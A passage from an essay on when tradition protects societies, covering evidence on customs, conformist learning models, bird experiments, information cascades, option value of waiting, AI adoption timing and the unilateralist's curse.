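The rule works well for fences, because somebody built them for a reason that a reformer can usually discover. Nobody designed the washing of manioc, and asking the people who do it may not help. Applied strictly, the rule would require keeping every custom that nobody can explain, including the useless ones. It is more practical to expect reformers to look hard for a reason before giving up a custom, and to be more careful when the harm would be slow to appear.

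Burke and Hayek also need a factual premise, that customs survived because they had good effects. Cooking provides some evidence for this. The biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman examined 4,578 recipes from traditional cookbooks around the world. Cooks in hot countries, where meat spoils faster, used more spices, including more of those that kill bacteria best. This is better evidence than a single striking custom, because Billing and Sherman did not select recipes they already knew to be useful. Levy's example from Fiji also supports the premise. Pregnant women there avoid the most toxic seafood, which lowers their risk of miscarriage, though some say they avoid shark because it would give the baby rough skin.

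But a custom can survive for other reasons. According to the Notre Dame page, selection favours whatever helps people survive and reproduce, which need not be true, kind or pleasant, and some customs survive only by luck. Levy notes that a catchy tune spreads even among people who hate it, although complex practices probably can't spread that way. And if every society shares a custom, we can't tell from its survival whether an alternative would have been better, because none has been tried.

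Some customs also last because they serve powerful people at others' expense. *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (Nunn, 2022) describes research by Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, who found that in counties of the American South that had more enslaved people in 1860, white people today express more racial resentment and are more likely to oppose affirmative action. Migration probably doesn't explain the pattern, and survey data show that parents pass racial bias on to their children. Nunn thinks these attitudes once benefited white Southerners, while doing terrible harm to Black people, and now damage the whole society, for instance by wasting talent.

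This is a serious objection to Burke and Hayek, but the claim about catastrophe requires only that an old custom be unlikely to destroy the society that keeps it, however unjust the custom may be. Suppose a custom had a 1% chance each year of ruining its society. The society would have about a 0.7% chance of lasting 500 years, so a custom that has lasted that long is probably less dangerous. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the society would have a 61% chance of lasting, and its survival would be weak evidence that the custom was safe. Looking only at surviving societies also biases the evidence. If a thousand societies had adopted the more dangerous custom, about seven would still exist after 500 years, and people in each could cite its long history as evidence that the custom was safe.

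### Do stable climates make people traditional?

If tradition is useful because it preserves what worked before, people should rely on it more where their ancestors' conditions changed less. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, tested this prediction. Their model is a version of Rogers', with traditionalists as the copiers. Everyone else pays a cost, κ, to learn which action is right. The right action earns β, the wrong one loses β, and Δ is the chance of an upheaval between generations. The share of traditionalists settles at

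(κ − Δβ) / [κ(1 − Δ)]

or at zero if Δ exceeds κ/β. With β = 1 and κ = 0.5, a 10% chance of upheaval gives 89% traditionalists, a 30% chance gives 57%, and a 50% chance gives none. (Setting κ to 0.9 and Δ to 0.8 gives the 56% of snerdwumps that copied in Rogers' example.)

To measure upheaval, Giuliano and Nunn used temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, corals and other traces. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy generations and calculated how much the average temperature varied between generations in the homelands of 1,292 ethnic groups. They then used answers from the World Values Survey, in which people rate from 1 to 6 how closely they resemble someone who thinks it important to follow the customs of their family or religion.

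Across 74 countries, people whose ancestors had lived with a less stable climate valued tradition less. When ancestral climate instability was one standard deviation higher, people rated the importance of tradition 0.20 points lower, or 36% of a standard deviation. In this comparison, Giuliano and Nunn controlled for income, distance from the equator and the complexity of the ancestral societies. When they compared ethnic groups within the same country, the effect shrank to 0.08 points, or about 5% of a standard deviation. Much of the larger figure may therefore reflect other differences between countries.

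Giuliano and Nunn also examined whether customs last longer among people whose ancestors lived in stable climates. Among countries with the most stable ancestral climates, a ten-point difference in the share of women in the labour force in 1970 predicted a 6.6-point difference in 2012, but among those with the least stable it predicted almost none. In the United States, children of immigrants from countries with unstable climates were less likely to marry within their ancestral group or to speak its language at home.

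Other economists dispute the results for individuals. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) replicated the study in a paper named after the original, *Understanding cultural persistence and change*. They compared the published descriptions with the code and listed 26 coding mistakes. After they corrected the mistakes they could, 9 of the 17 main estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero. The results on immigrants' languages were especially fragile. Bertoli and colleagues did not retest the comparison between countries.

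Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, replied that their tables were correct and that most of the "mistakes" were reasonable choices about whom to include. For example, the critics dropped people with no metropolitan area code, which removed rural America. Giuliano and Nunn conceded that some estimates for Indigenous languages became much weaker without rural residents, but pointed out that one sample had shrunk from about 35,000 people to under 10,000. Bertoli and colleagues maintained their criticism when they published the replication in a journal in 2026. The prediction has some support, but the effect within countries is small and the evidence from immigrants is uncertain. Evidence that people value tradition also doesn't prove that tradition ever saved anyone from disaster.

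### Customs that outlive their conditions

People who rely on tradition because it suited their ancestors adjust slowly when conditions change, so they keep following practices that suited the old conditions. Nunn calls this mismatch. In the model, if 80% of people are traditionalists, about half the population still follows the old practice three generations (about sixty years) after the change, and a tenth still follows it after ten generations.

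Nunn's clearest example comes from David Atkin's study of people who move between Indian states. Migrants keep the tastes they grew up with, even where their favourite foods are scarce and expensive. The most affected eat 7% fewer calories than they would on the local diet, in a country where malnutrition is common.

Outsiders can't easily tell a mismatched custom from a useful one, because followers may be unable to justify either one. Governments and aid agencies in Africa have often encouraged nomadic herders to settle because they see nomadic life as outdated. But among the Turkana, researchers found more illness, more child deaths and more stunted children in settled families than in nomadic ones. Some of that gap may have existed before the families settled, since famine relief tends to attract the poorest herders. Officials in Bali made a similar mistake about the religious rules for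 planting rice.

Tradition can contain lessons only about hazards that earlier generations met and survived. People learned to wash manioc because some households ate it badly prepared and fell ill while others stayed well. They could not have learned from a hazard that had never occurred, or passed on a lesson from one that killed everyone. Nunn argues that climate change and pandemics differ from most past dangers because they require cooperation with other nations and, for climate change, with people not yet born. No ancestral custom addresses engineered viruses. A society that refuses a new technology simply because it is new may escape the danger, but only through a general resistance to novelty that would also have kept out a vaccine.

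An old idea may suit a new problem. Nunn quotes a Nigerian chief who told a colonial committee in 1917 that land belongs to one huge family, most of whose members are dead or not yet born. Burke described society similarly. Nunn suggests that people who think this way may look after natural resources better than people who regard land as the property of its present owners. The evidence is thin, but the possibility is a reason to keep many traditions alive, since nobody knows in advance which will be useful.

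### When reasoning removes a protection

The Naskapi, caribou hunters in Labrador, used to decide where to hunt by heating a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and reading the cracks as a map. Caribou learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so a hunter does best to choose places at random, which people are bad at. Henrich suggests that the ritual "may have provided a crude randomizing device". If so, a hunter who realized only that bones can't foretell anything would probably go back to wherever he last saw caribou, and catch fewer. A hunter who also understood the value of randomness could replace the ritual with dice.

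In *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, Goetz argues more broadly that reasoning can remove the blind spots that keep dangerous ideas harmless. The main statistic comes from a study of 75 Muslim terrorists. More than half had attended a Western college, while only 9% had attended a religious school. Goetz infers that Western education had taught them to follow their beliefs to logical conclusions. But people who can live and travel in the West are also better able to attack it, so the figures don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of opportunity. Goetz advises people to be careful when they depart from everyone around them and to treat revulsion at a conclusion as a warning, but adds that most people already worry too much about standing out.

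Scott Alexander's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* applies the idea to whole societies. Alexander had earlier argued that debate favours people who are right because they have better arguments. The later essay considers questions where the easy arguments mostly support the wrong answer and the good ones are hard to find. On such questions, more study leads people further from the truth until they have studied a great deal.

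Alexander's main example is Britain around 1900, where many of the best-educated people favoured socialism. They could see sweatshops and great inherited wealth, and Hayek and Ludwig von Mises had not yet published their arguments against central planning. Much of the public opposed socialism anyway, for reasons such as king, country and God. Alexander thinks the public was right, but admits this may have been a coincidence.

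One case chosen with hindsight can't settle that. The same loyalty to king and country helped recruit volunteers in 1914 for a war that killed hundreds of thousands of them. Britain also adopted part of what the reformers wanted. It introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and national insurance in 1911 without nationalizing the economy, and could see how each measure worked. Alexander similarly recommends trying changes on a small scale before extending them. Alexander also repeats a reader's objection that questioning tradition is itself a tradition, about five hundred years old, and has been more successful than almost any other.

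Some people who work on AI safety have a related worry about machines that are good at philosophy. Many useful beliefs have weak foundations, such as the belief that all humans have equal worth and natural rights. As people and AI systems get better at philosophy, more of them may notice this. They may be able to replace such beliefs only with uncertainty, and nobody can predict how a society of uncertain people would behave.

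Others reply that a norm doesn't need a false belief to support it, because people can keep it once they see that it is useful. That works less well when nobody is watching, since fear of God may hold back someone whom concern for the general good would not. A second reply is that people who are better at philosophy should be less sure of themselves, and so less likely to act on a half-finished argument. This seems right about careful thinkers, but an AI system's advice will also reach people who want only the conclusion.

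AI could also help people understand their customs. A system that accounted for cyanide could explain to the Tukanoan mother why she should keep washing her manioc, which her elders could not do. But one that accounted only for the bitter taste would tell her to stop, and would give the same advice in every other village that asked.

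## When conformity itself causes the disaster

A custom protects people only while the conditions that shaped it last. Whitehead and Richerson (2009), in *The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse*, simulated populations that kept copying through a long stable period and then died out when conditions changed. Copying can also cause the opposite disaster, in which everyone adopts something new because the first few people did.

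### Copying through a long calm

Whitehead and Richerson's result depends on how the environment varies. In a "white" environment, quick and slow changes are equally large, so this year's rainfall doesn't help predict next year's. In a "red" one, most of the variation comes from large, rare shifts, such as a dry century after three wet ones. *Learning, climate and the evolution of cultural capacity* (2007) describes simulated contests between 15 ways of learning. Learning for oneself did best when variation was large and white, while red variation favoured copying. Temperatures usually aren't red enough to favour copying, but the numbers of many animals are, so a hunter has more to gain from copying than you would expect from the weather alone.

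The collapse begins during a calm period, when copying works well. As in Rogers' model, copiers save the effort of learning for themselves. What they copy is nearly always still suitable, so they leave more offspring than individual learners, who become rare and may disappear. People then learn only from each other, and their behaviour no longer follows the environment. This does no harm until a large shift comes. People then carry on as before, fewer of them survive, and the population may shrink or die out.

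Rogers' snerdwumps escaped this fate because upheavals came often enough to keep some of them learning for themselves. In Giuliano and Nunn's model, fewer people do so when upheavals are rarer. If the right action brings a benefit of 1 and learning subtracts 0.5, then 1% of people learn for themselves with one upheaval in a hundred generations, and 0.1% with one in a thousand. In a village of 200, 1% is two people, and a single accident could kill both. This may be why small populations in Whitehead and Richerson's simulations were more likely to end up with only copiers.

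That risk also rose when individual learning was more costly and when the environment was "redder", meaning that slow fluctuations were larger relative to fast ones. Conformity raised it too, presumably because a newly discovered better behaviour is at first far too rare for conformists to adopt. The risk was lower when the environment varied more, which kept individual learning useful, and when people copied their parents instead of the whole population.

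Once only copiers remained, extinction was likely unless they copied successful individuals. Copying success helps because a few people may happen to behave in a way that suits the new conditions, and others can follow them without knowing why the behavior works. But this requires that some variety in behavior survived the stable period and that people can easily tell who is doing well. In *Meta-control of social learning strategies*, simulated populations that copied success adapted best after a change when rewards were fairly certain, but conformists earned more when uncertainty was high. People who copy success are also quick to adopt practices whose harm comes late, so a society that relied on copying success would cope better with a drought but be more likely to take up a ruinous new practice.

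Bossan (2013), in *The evolution of social learning*, calls it "informational breakdown" when a population loses all its individual learners. A population of pure conformists choosing between two options settles on one permanently, so if each option is better half the time, the population does no better than chance. But Bossan points out that in another model, by Rendell and colleagues, breakdown required a rigid spatial arrangement and individual learning that used up more than 30% of the possible benefit. Adding further ways of learning prevented it.

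The loss of individual learning may also contribute more to disaster than conformity itself. Conformity is dangerous when conformists have only one another to copy. According to *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists*, populations in rapidly changing environments do best with many individual learners and a strong conformist bias among everyone else. The individual learners find out what works, and conformity can help establish what they find.

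Whitehead and Richerson think their model broadly fits some historical collapses. Jones (2009), in *Conformists may kill civilizations*, gives the example of the Norse settlers who reached Greenland about a thousand years ago and kept living much as they had in Scandinavia. They did not adopt the Inuit's more effective methods as the climate grew harsher, and they eventually died out, possibly from malnutrition. Another suggested example is the Maya, who stopped building temples about 1,200 years ago, perhaps because of ecological change combined with cultural inertia. Neither case tests the model, because a conservative society can also die out when no change available to it would have saved it, and nobody can now count how many Norse farmers experimented. The biologist Luke Rendell told Jones that collapse through conformity was plausible, but that researchers lacked the data on human behaviour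 to test such models.

### Birds that gave up a tradition

Researchers can test part of the model on wild birds by giving them a tradition and then making it less rewarding. *Counting conformity*, by Aplin, Farine and colleagues, discusses an experiment in which trained great tits introduced one of two feeding techniques into each of five wild populations. The birds could reach food by pushing a door open from either side. Others learned by watching, with a conformist bias towards the more common technique.

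Aplin, Sheldon and McElreath later reduced the reward for the established technique. Within 14 days, 49% of the birds had switched to the technique that now gave better food, and younger birds switched faster. The researchers fitted a learning model to each bird's choices and found no evidence that birds copied whichever neighbours were eating best. Few birds seem to have discovered the other technique by exploring alone. Instead, they combined conformity with attention to their own rewards. A bird might try the less common technique after seeing another bird use it, get better food, and then use it more often. As that technique spread, conformity would have begun to favour it.

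Chimento, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin (2024), in *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs*, conclude that conformity "did not create a trap" for the great tits they studied. The experiment shows that conformists can leave a tradition that no longer serves them well. But it doesn't refute Whitehead and Richerson, because the populations in their model collapse after losing the ability to judge results for themselves, which the tits still had. The experiment lasted two weeks, far too short for natural selection to remove that ability. The birds also had an easy problem, since the better option was on the other side of the same door and gave its reward at once. Even so, about half of them had not switched by the end.

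Habit may explain the behavior of the birds that stayed. In *Population turnover facilitates cultural selection for efficiency in birds* (2021), Chimento, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin taught captive groups of six tits to open a door from its slower side. They replaced two birds every week for four weeks in nine groups and left nine other groups unchanged. The faster technique became the most common in seven of the nine changing groups but only one of the nine stable ones.

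Thirteen birds in the stable groups discovered the faster technique, compared with eight in the changing groups, but they rarely kept using it. Only five of the 21 discoverers across both kinds of group adopted it permanently. Each extra day of practice with the slow technique made a bird less likely to switch, while conformity did not reliably predict which birds switched. Experienced birds made most of the discoveries, and newcomers without old habits took them up. A society may therefore fail to change even when some of its members have found a better method, and newcomers or a new generation may help more than extra inventors.

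The 2024 experiment suggests that birds respond faster when they can see that conditions have changed. Chimento and colleagues moved tits into groups that used the opposite side of the door and got better food from it. On the first day, the newcomers had about a 90% chance of using the residents' technique if the new aviary looked different (pine instead of deciduous trees, or the reverse), compared with about 50% if it looked the same, although most birds in theK second group switched later. Birds in unfamiliar surroundings seemed to pay attention to the food the residents were getting. A hazard that causes no visible change would not prompt people to look at how others are doing.

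Sparrows did worse than the tits. In *Increased initial task difficulty drives social foragers to develop sub-optimal conformity*, sparrows joined groups that all fed from one kind of covered well. Competition had made another kind more rewarding, and the newcomers could open it and had more success when they did, but they still preferred the group's choice through all eight sessions. In an earlier experiment with an easier task, sparrows had begun to move to the better wells within four sessions. Results also differ between species, and *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches* calls the evidence for conformity in animals "mixed and controversial". The tits show that conformists can escape a bad tradition, but the sparrows show that they may not, especially when the behavior they learned first was hard to learn.

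### Information cascades

The tits corrected themselves because they kept using their own experience, but people in an information cascade have good reasons to stop using theirs. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can lead a whole population to the same mistake, even if nobody likes conforming or fears standing out. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

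Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt a new policy that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. The policy is in fact bad.

The first person follows their own evidence, so they have a 30% chance of adopting the policy. The second person can infer that evidence from the first person's choice. If the second person's own evidence agrees with it, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and they toss a coin.

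Suppose the first two people have adopted the policy and the third has evidence against it. That evidence cancels out the first person's. The second person's choice still counts slightly in the policy's favour, since they probably had favourable evidence too, though they may only have tossed a coin. The policy therefore looks 57% likely to be good, and the third person adopts it. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted it whatever their evidence, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth therefore faces the same calculation as the third and adopts the policy too, as does everyone after them.

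The chance of such a start is 19.5%. Either the first two people both have misleading evidence (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or only the first does and the coin then falls the wrong way (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105). The first two people both reject the policy 59.5% of the time, which starts a cascade in the right direction. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the third person starts afresh. In the long run, about 25% of cascades go wrong (0.195/(0.195 + 0.595)).

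If the same people voted without seeing one another's choices, a majority of 11 would be right 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 would be wrong about once in 77,000 votes. In a cascade, the hundredth person is hardly more likely to be right than the third. For private evidence that is right with probability p, the long-run chance of a wrong cascade is (1 − p)(2 − p)/[2(1 − p + p²)], which gives these values:

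| Private evidence is right | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of 101 independent voters is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | Almost never |

People in the queue still do slightly better than they would alone, so each of them is right to copy. But copying keeps nearly all of the group's evidence private, so the group does far worse than it could. Rogers' copiers also deprive others of information by doing what is sensible for themselves.

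A respected first mover can make this worse. Suppose everyone knows that the first person's evidence is right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the rest. The second person then copies the first instead of tossing a coin when their evidence conflicts. Everyone else copies too, so the whole group is wrong 29% of the time. If the first person's evidence is right only 69% of the time, the second trusts their own, and later people have more evidence to use. The group is then wrong only about 20% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the best-informed people to decide last, though they admit this is unlikely to happen by itself.

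The model depends on people seeing others' choices but not their reasons. If everyone could see all the earlier evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence would change the group's choice. A yes-or-no choice also hides how confident someone is, so an enthusiastic adopter looks the same as one who tossed a coin. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Lee in which people can choose by degrees and generally settle on the right action. A government therefore gives its neighbours more to learn from if it publishes its reasons, or adopts a policy only as far as its evidence supports.

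Surgeons may have followed a cascade when they routinely removed children's tonsils. For decades they operated on millions of children without controlled studies to support the practice. Most of the operations were unnecessary, and some children were injured or died. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate of tonsil removal and others had three times that rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was differences in medical opinion. This variation fits a cascade in which doctors in each region ignored their own evidence and followed a few early colleagues, but parents' demands or local training could also have produced it.

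### When the correction comes too late

A cascade is fragile because it contains so little evidence. In the example where private evidence is 70% accurate, two adoptions make the policy look 75% likely to be good, and a million further adoptions leave that figure unchanged. Suppose a public report then finds that the policy is bad, and that such reports are right only 60% of the time. The figure drops to 67%. A person whose private evidence also points against the policy now thinks it is only 47% likely to be good and rejects it. The report has led people to use their own evidence again, even though it is less reliable than any one person's private evidence.

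Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when private evidence is right 75% of the time and there are no such reports, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. One report per thousand people, on average, raises this chance to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

Villagers in New Mexico reversed a change of this kind in the 1940s. A new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as their old seed, and the share of growers who planted it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because they thought the new corn tasted worse. They lost little by trying it, since they could evidently still plant the old seed.

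This is why Bikhchandani and colleagues can write that wrong decisions "can be rapidly reversed". But in their formal model, each person decides once, and new evidence changes only the choices of people who have yet to decide. The 98% figure is for the thousandth person and does not cover the hundreds who chose wrongly before the reports came out. Better evidence about tonsils could spare the next child an operation, but it could not bring back a child who had died in one. If a policy irreversibly harmed every society that adopted it, better evidence would help only the societies that had not yet done so. If the first convincing evidence was the disaster itself, every society might already have adopted the policy.

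Fragility can also lead people to abandon a sound custom merely because they suspect that times have changed. In another of the paper's examples, private evidence is right 90% of the time, and at one point there is a 5% chance that the right choice has changed. People aren't sure whether it has, and they know that their cascade rests on little evidence, so the chance that they reverse their behaviour is more than 9%.

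Conformity is harder to break when it rests on something other than a cascade. People who fear punishment, as many did in historical mass movements, or who gain by doing what others do, have more reason to conform as more people conform. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect most real cases to mix these motives with cascades. A policy could therefore spread on very little evidence and then become entrenched once people began to enforce it. A public report that would have stopped the policy in its first year could then have no effect in its tenth.

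The same authors suggest that it may be better to keep groups apart and let later people compare their choices. If three groups in the 70% example each form a cascade without seeing the others, a newcomer who sides with the majority will be right about 85% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who sees only one group. If all three groups had watched the same first few people, their agreement would add no information.

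## Separate societies, waiting, and hazards that one actor can release

A society can learn from another's mistake only if the mistake would have the same result at home and the news arrives in time. Suppose ten societies are considering the same new policy, which has a 10% chance of ruining any society that adopts it. If the flaw is shared, the policy is either safe everywhere or ruinous everywhere, as with a pesticide that may slowly poison people. If the flaws are independent, the result in each society depends on its own soil, laws or luck.

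| What happens | Average number of societies lost | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| All adopt at once, shared flaw | 1 | 10% |
| All adopt at once, independent flaws | 1 | One in ten billion |
| One goes first, shared flaw, harm shows in time | 0.1 | None |
| One goes first, shared flaw, harm shows too late | 1 | 10% |
| One goes first, independent flaws | 1 | One in ten billion |

When all ten societies adopt the policy at once and the flaws are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be ruined. When the flaw is shared and one society goes first, there is a 10% chance that the policy ruins it. If it does, the other nine refuse the policy, so the average loss is a tenth of a society. But waiting doesn't protect the others if the harm shows only after they have joined. They also learn nothing by waiting if the flaws are independent, because they can't tell from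 the first society's survival whether they would survive too.

Real cases will often lie in between. If a shared flaw has a 50% chance of showing before the other nine societies decide, the average loss is 0.55 societies and the chance of losing all ten is 5%. If nothing has gone wrong by then, the chance that the policy is flawed has fallen only from 10% to about 5%, which gives the other nine governments little reassurance.

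How closely societies copy one another affects which row of the table applies. A government that copies a neighbour's law word for word also copies any flaws, but it can learn a lot from what happens to the neighbour. If it adapts the law to local customs, its risk is more independent of the neighbour's, but the neighbour's experience is a less useful guide. Governments are more likely to end up with the same flaws when they all start from the same draft or ask the same AI adviser.

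### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s economists worked out how to value a delay of this kind. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner could preserve or permanently develop. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners commonly replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average and then compared totals. Both papers concluded that this method favours irreversible projects too much, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk, because it ignores the chance to learn more before choosing.

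*Option value* is what a decision-maker gains by being able to choose after learning more. Suppose that each of the ten societies would gain 20 units from a sound policy and lose 100 from ruin. Adopting at once is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 units on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Now suppose that a society waits while another one tries the policy, and that the delay reduces its possible gain from 20 units to 18. If the policy proves sound, the society adopts it and gains the 18 units. If not, it declines and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 units on average, about twice as much as adopting at once.

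A society that waited equally long but learned nothing would still adopt the policy, because its expected gain would be 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 100 = 6.2 units. The option value is therefore 16.2 − 6.2 = 10 units, which equals the expected loss from the ruin that the better-informed society avoids. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) proves that option value is never negative and stresses that postponing a decision gains nothing unless the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

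Waiting isn't always best. In our example, if the delay reduced the payoff by 12 units instead of 2, waiting would be worth only 7.2, and a society would do better to take the risk at once. Fisher and Hanemann wrote *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) partly to correct a critic who had confused option value with the net benefit of waiting.

Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that governments that postpone climate action avoid spending money they can't recover, but allow warming they can't reverse. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that "irreversible" is poorly defined, since time runs one way and every loss is in a sense permanent. Option value may also be small in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value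 justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

Another difficulty with ten societies is that one has to go first. With a benefit of 20 units, the first society gains 8 on average and the nine that wait gain 16.2 each, so every society would prefer that another begin. If a sound policy were worth only 10 units, the first society could expect to lose one unit. None would volunteer, although the other nine together could expect to gain about 73 units if one did (assuming that the delay cost each of them one unit). Rogers' copiers have the same problem, since they depend on individual learners but it isn't advantageous to be one. The nine could offer to compensate the first society, but payment would be of little use if the policy had destroyed it.

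### Forty years to adopt a technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the same reasoning to technologies such as generative AI, which many industries can adopt at once. In their model, each sector of an economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, but each year without one makes people more confident that it won't. If a disaster comes, it damages every sector using the technology, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage is greater the more powerful the technology has become.

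Acemoglu and Lensman calculate when a planner who cared about the whole society would let each sector switch. In their illustration, the chance of a disaster is 20% at the start, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors that use the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Their formula gives these results for as long as no disaster occurs:

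| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of one | Sectors that should have switched (2.6% growth) | Sectors that should have switched (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

The planner first adopts the technology in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, then adopts it faster as the remaining risk shrinks. Surprisingly, after the first few decades the planner is slower to adopt a technology that makes output grow faster. One reason is that a more powerful technology would do more damage in a disaster. The other is that the planner discounts future output by 4% a year, while output from the faster-growing technology grows by 3.8%. Output in the distant future therefore counts for almost as much as output today, so a few decades' delay gives up only a small part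 of the total.

People alive during those decades might not see it that way. After 40 years the faster technology would be about twice as productive as the old one, yet 70% of sectors would still be waiting to use it. And there was an 80% chance from the start that no disaster was coming. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their results depend on a few numbers that nobody knows well. For example, if the damage would be smaller than the benefits, a faster-growing technology should spread faster.

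The result also depends on people learning about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose a technology has a 25% chance of causing harm four times as large as its benefits. Adopting it then brings no net gain on average in the first period, so the best decision depends entirely on what people would learn for the second. If they can reverse the adoption, the best choice in Gans's model is to adopt everywhere at once, since a full trial is sure to reveal any harm. If they can't, the best choice is to start with half the economy. But if they can't reverse it and would discover the harm in time without using the technology at all, as Acemoglu and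 Lensman assume, they should wait.

So the case for delay depends on how people would discover the particular harm. In one of Fisher and Hanemann's examples, an oil company can't find out how much oil lies off the California coast without drilling, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. In the other, a biologist can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anybody clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought the second kind of learning was often more relevant to environmental damage. Social policies seem closer to the oil example, since it is hard to learn in a laboratory how a new family law will affect people's grandchildren. Several separate societies then have an advantage over a single large one, because one of them can try a policy while the others wait to see its effects.

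### Fewer cultures to compare

There may be fewer separate societies than there used to be. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson writes that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, largely independent and reluctant to change. Their surroundings changed slowly, and war, famine and disease tested them often. When one took up harmful habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into one culture that elites share worldwide.

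Hanson argues that the other conditions for healthy cultural evolution have also worsened. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, so customs have less time to adjust. People admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to whether the new norms help a society last. Most countries are rich, healthy and peaceful, so cultures rarely die out and bad norms survive. Differences in birth rates are the main selection pressure left, and they take centuries to work. Hanson exempts technology and business methods, which one firm can easily vary and which are improving at record rates. Hanson is concerned about norms that individuals can't easily change alone, such as those about marriage and raising children.

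Conformity helped keep each peasant village different from the next, but within a worldwide elite it has the opposite effect. It makes people everywhere follow the same norms, so no group is left to show how the alternatives turn out.

Hanson's main evidence that culture is going wrong is low fertility. Other possible signs are growing mental illness and drug addiction, overcomplicated laws, and too much spending on education and medicine. Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. But these trends don't show that a loss of variety caused the trouble. Contraception, schooling and city life could lower birth rates even if the world had many separate cultures. People also disagree about which trends are harmful, and families are smaller partly because many parents wanted them to be.

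*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, accepts much of his diagnosis but doubts his forecast. United Nations projections show the population peaking around 2080, and the essay is skeptical of any projections for the century or two after that. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, but Jones has written that its results "are not a forecast". Boyd and Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, think universities and research institutes have made innovation less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson grants that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts it will come soon enough. The essay considers this too pessimistic given recent progress.

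Even if the history is right, the protection was harsh. When a culture failed, the old variety did not save its people, but neighbours survived to take their land, much as nine of the ten societies usually survive when flaws are independent. Hanson acknowledges that splitting the world back into small, insular groups would slow innovation, and that reviving war, poverty and disease would be terrible.

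Hanson's forecast also implies that some separation remains. Insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim have been doubling about every twenty years, and at that rate they would grow a thousandfold in two centuries. Hanson expects them to take the dominant culture's place if it declines. That would be an enormous loss to anyone who values the present civilization, but humanity would recover from it. A hazard that also reached the Amish would be worse, and their separation would not protect them from it.

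### When one society can harm all the others

In the first example, a society that adopted a ruinous policy harmed only itself. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actions that affect everyone, no matter who takes them. They imagine twenty advanced countries, each able to cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead, and its decision affects all twenty.

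They call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several actors can each take an action that affects them all, and each relies on its own judgment of whether the action would do good. Nobody need be selfish or careless. Some will overestimate the benefits and others will underestimate them, and the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. If each of N actors has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, and they err independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

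1 − (1 − p)^N

If five actors each err 10% of the time, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten actors it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. The chance of losing at least one society was also 65% in the earlier case, where all ten adopted the policy and the flaws were independent. The other societies usually survived in that case, but here one society's mistake harms all ten.

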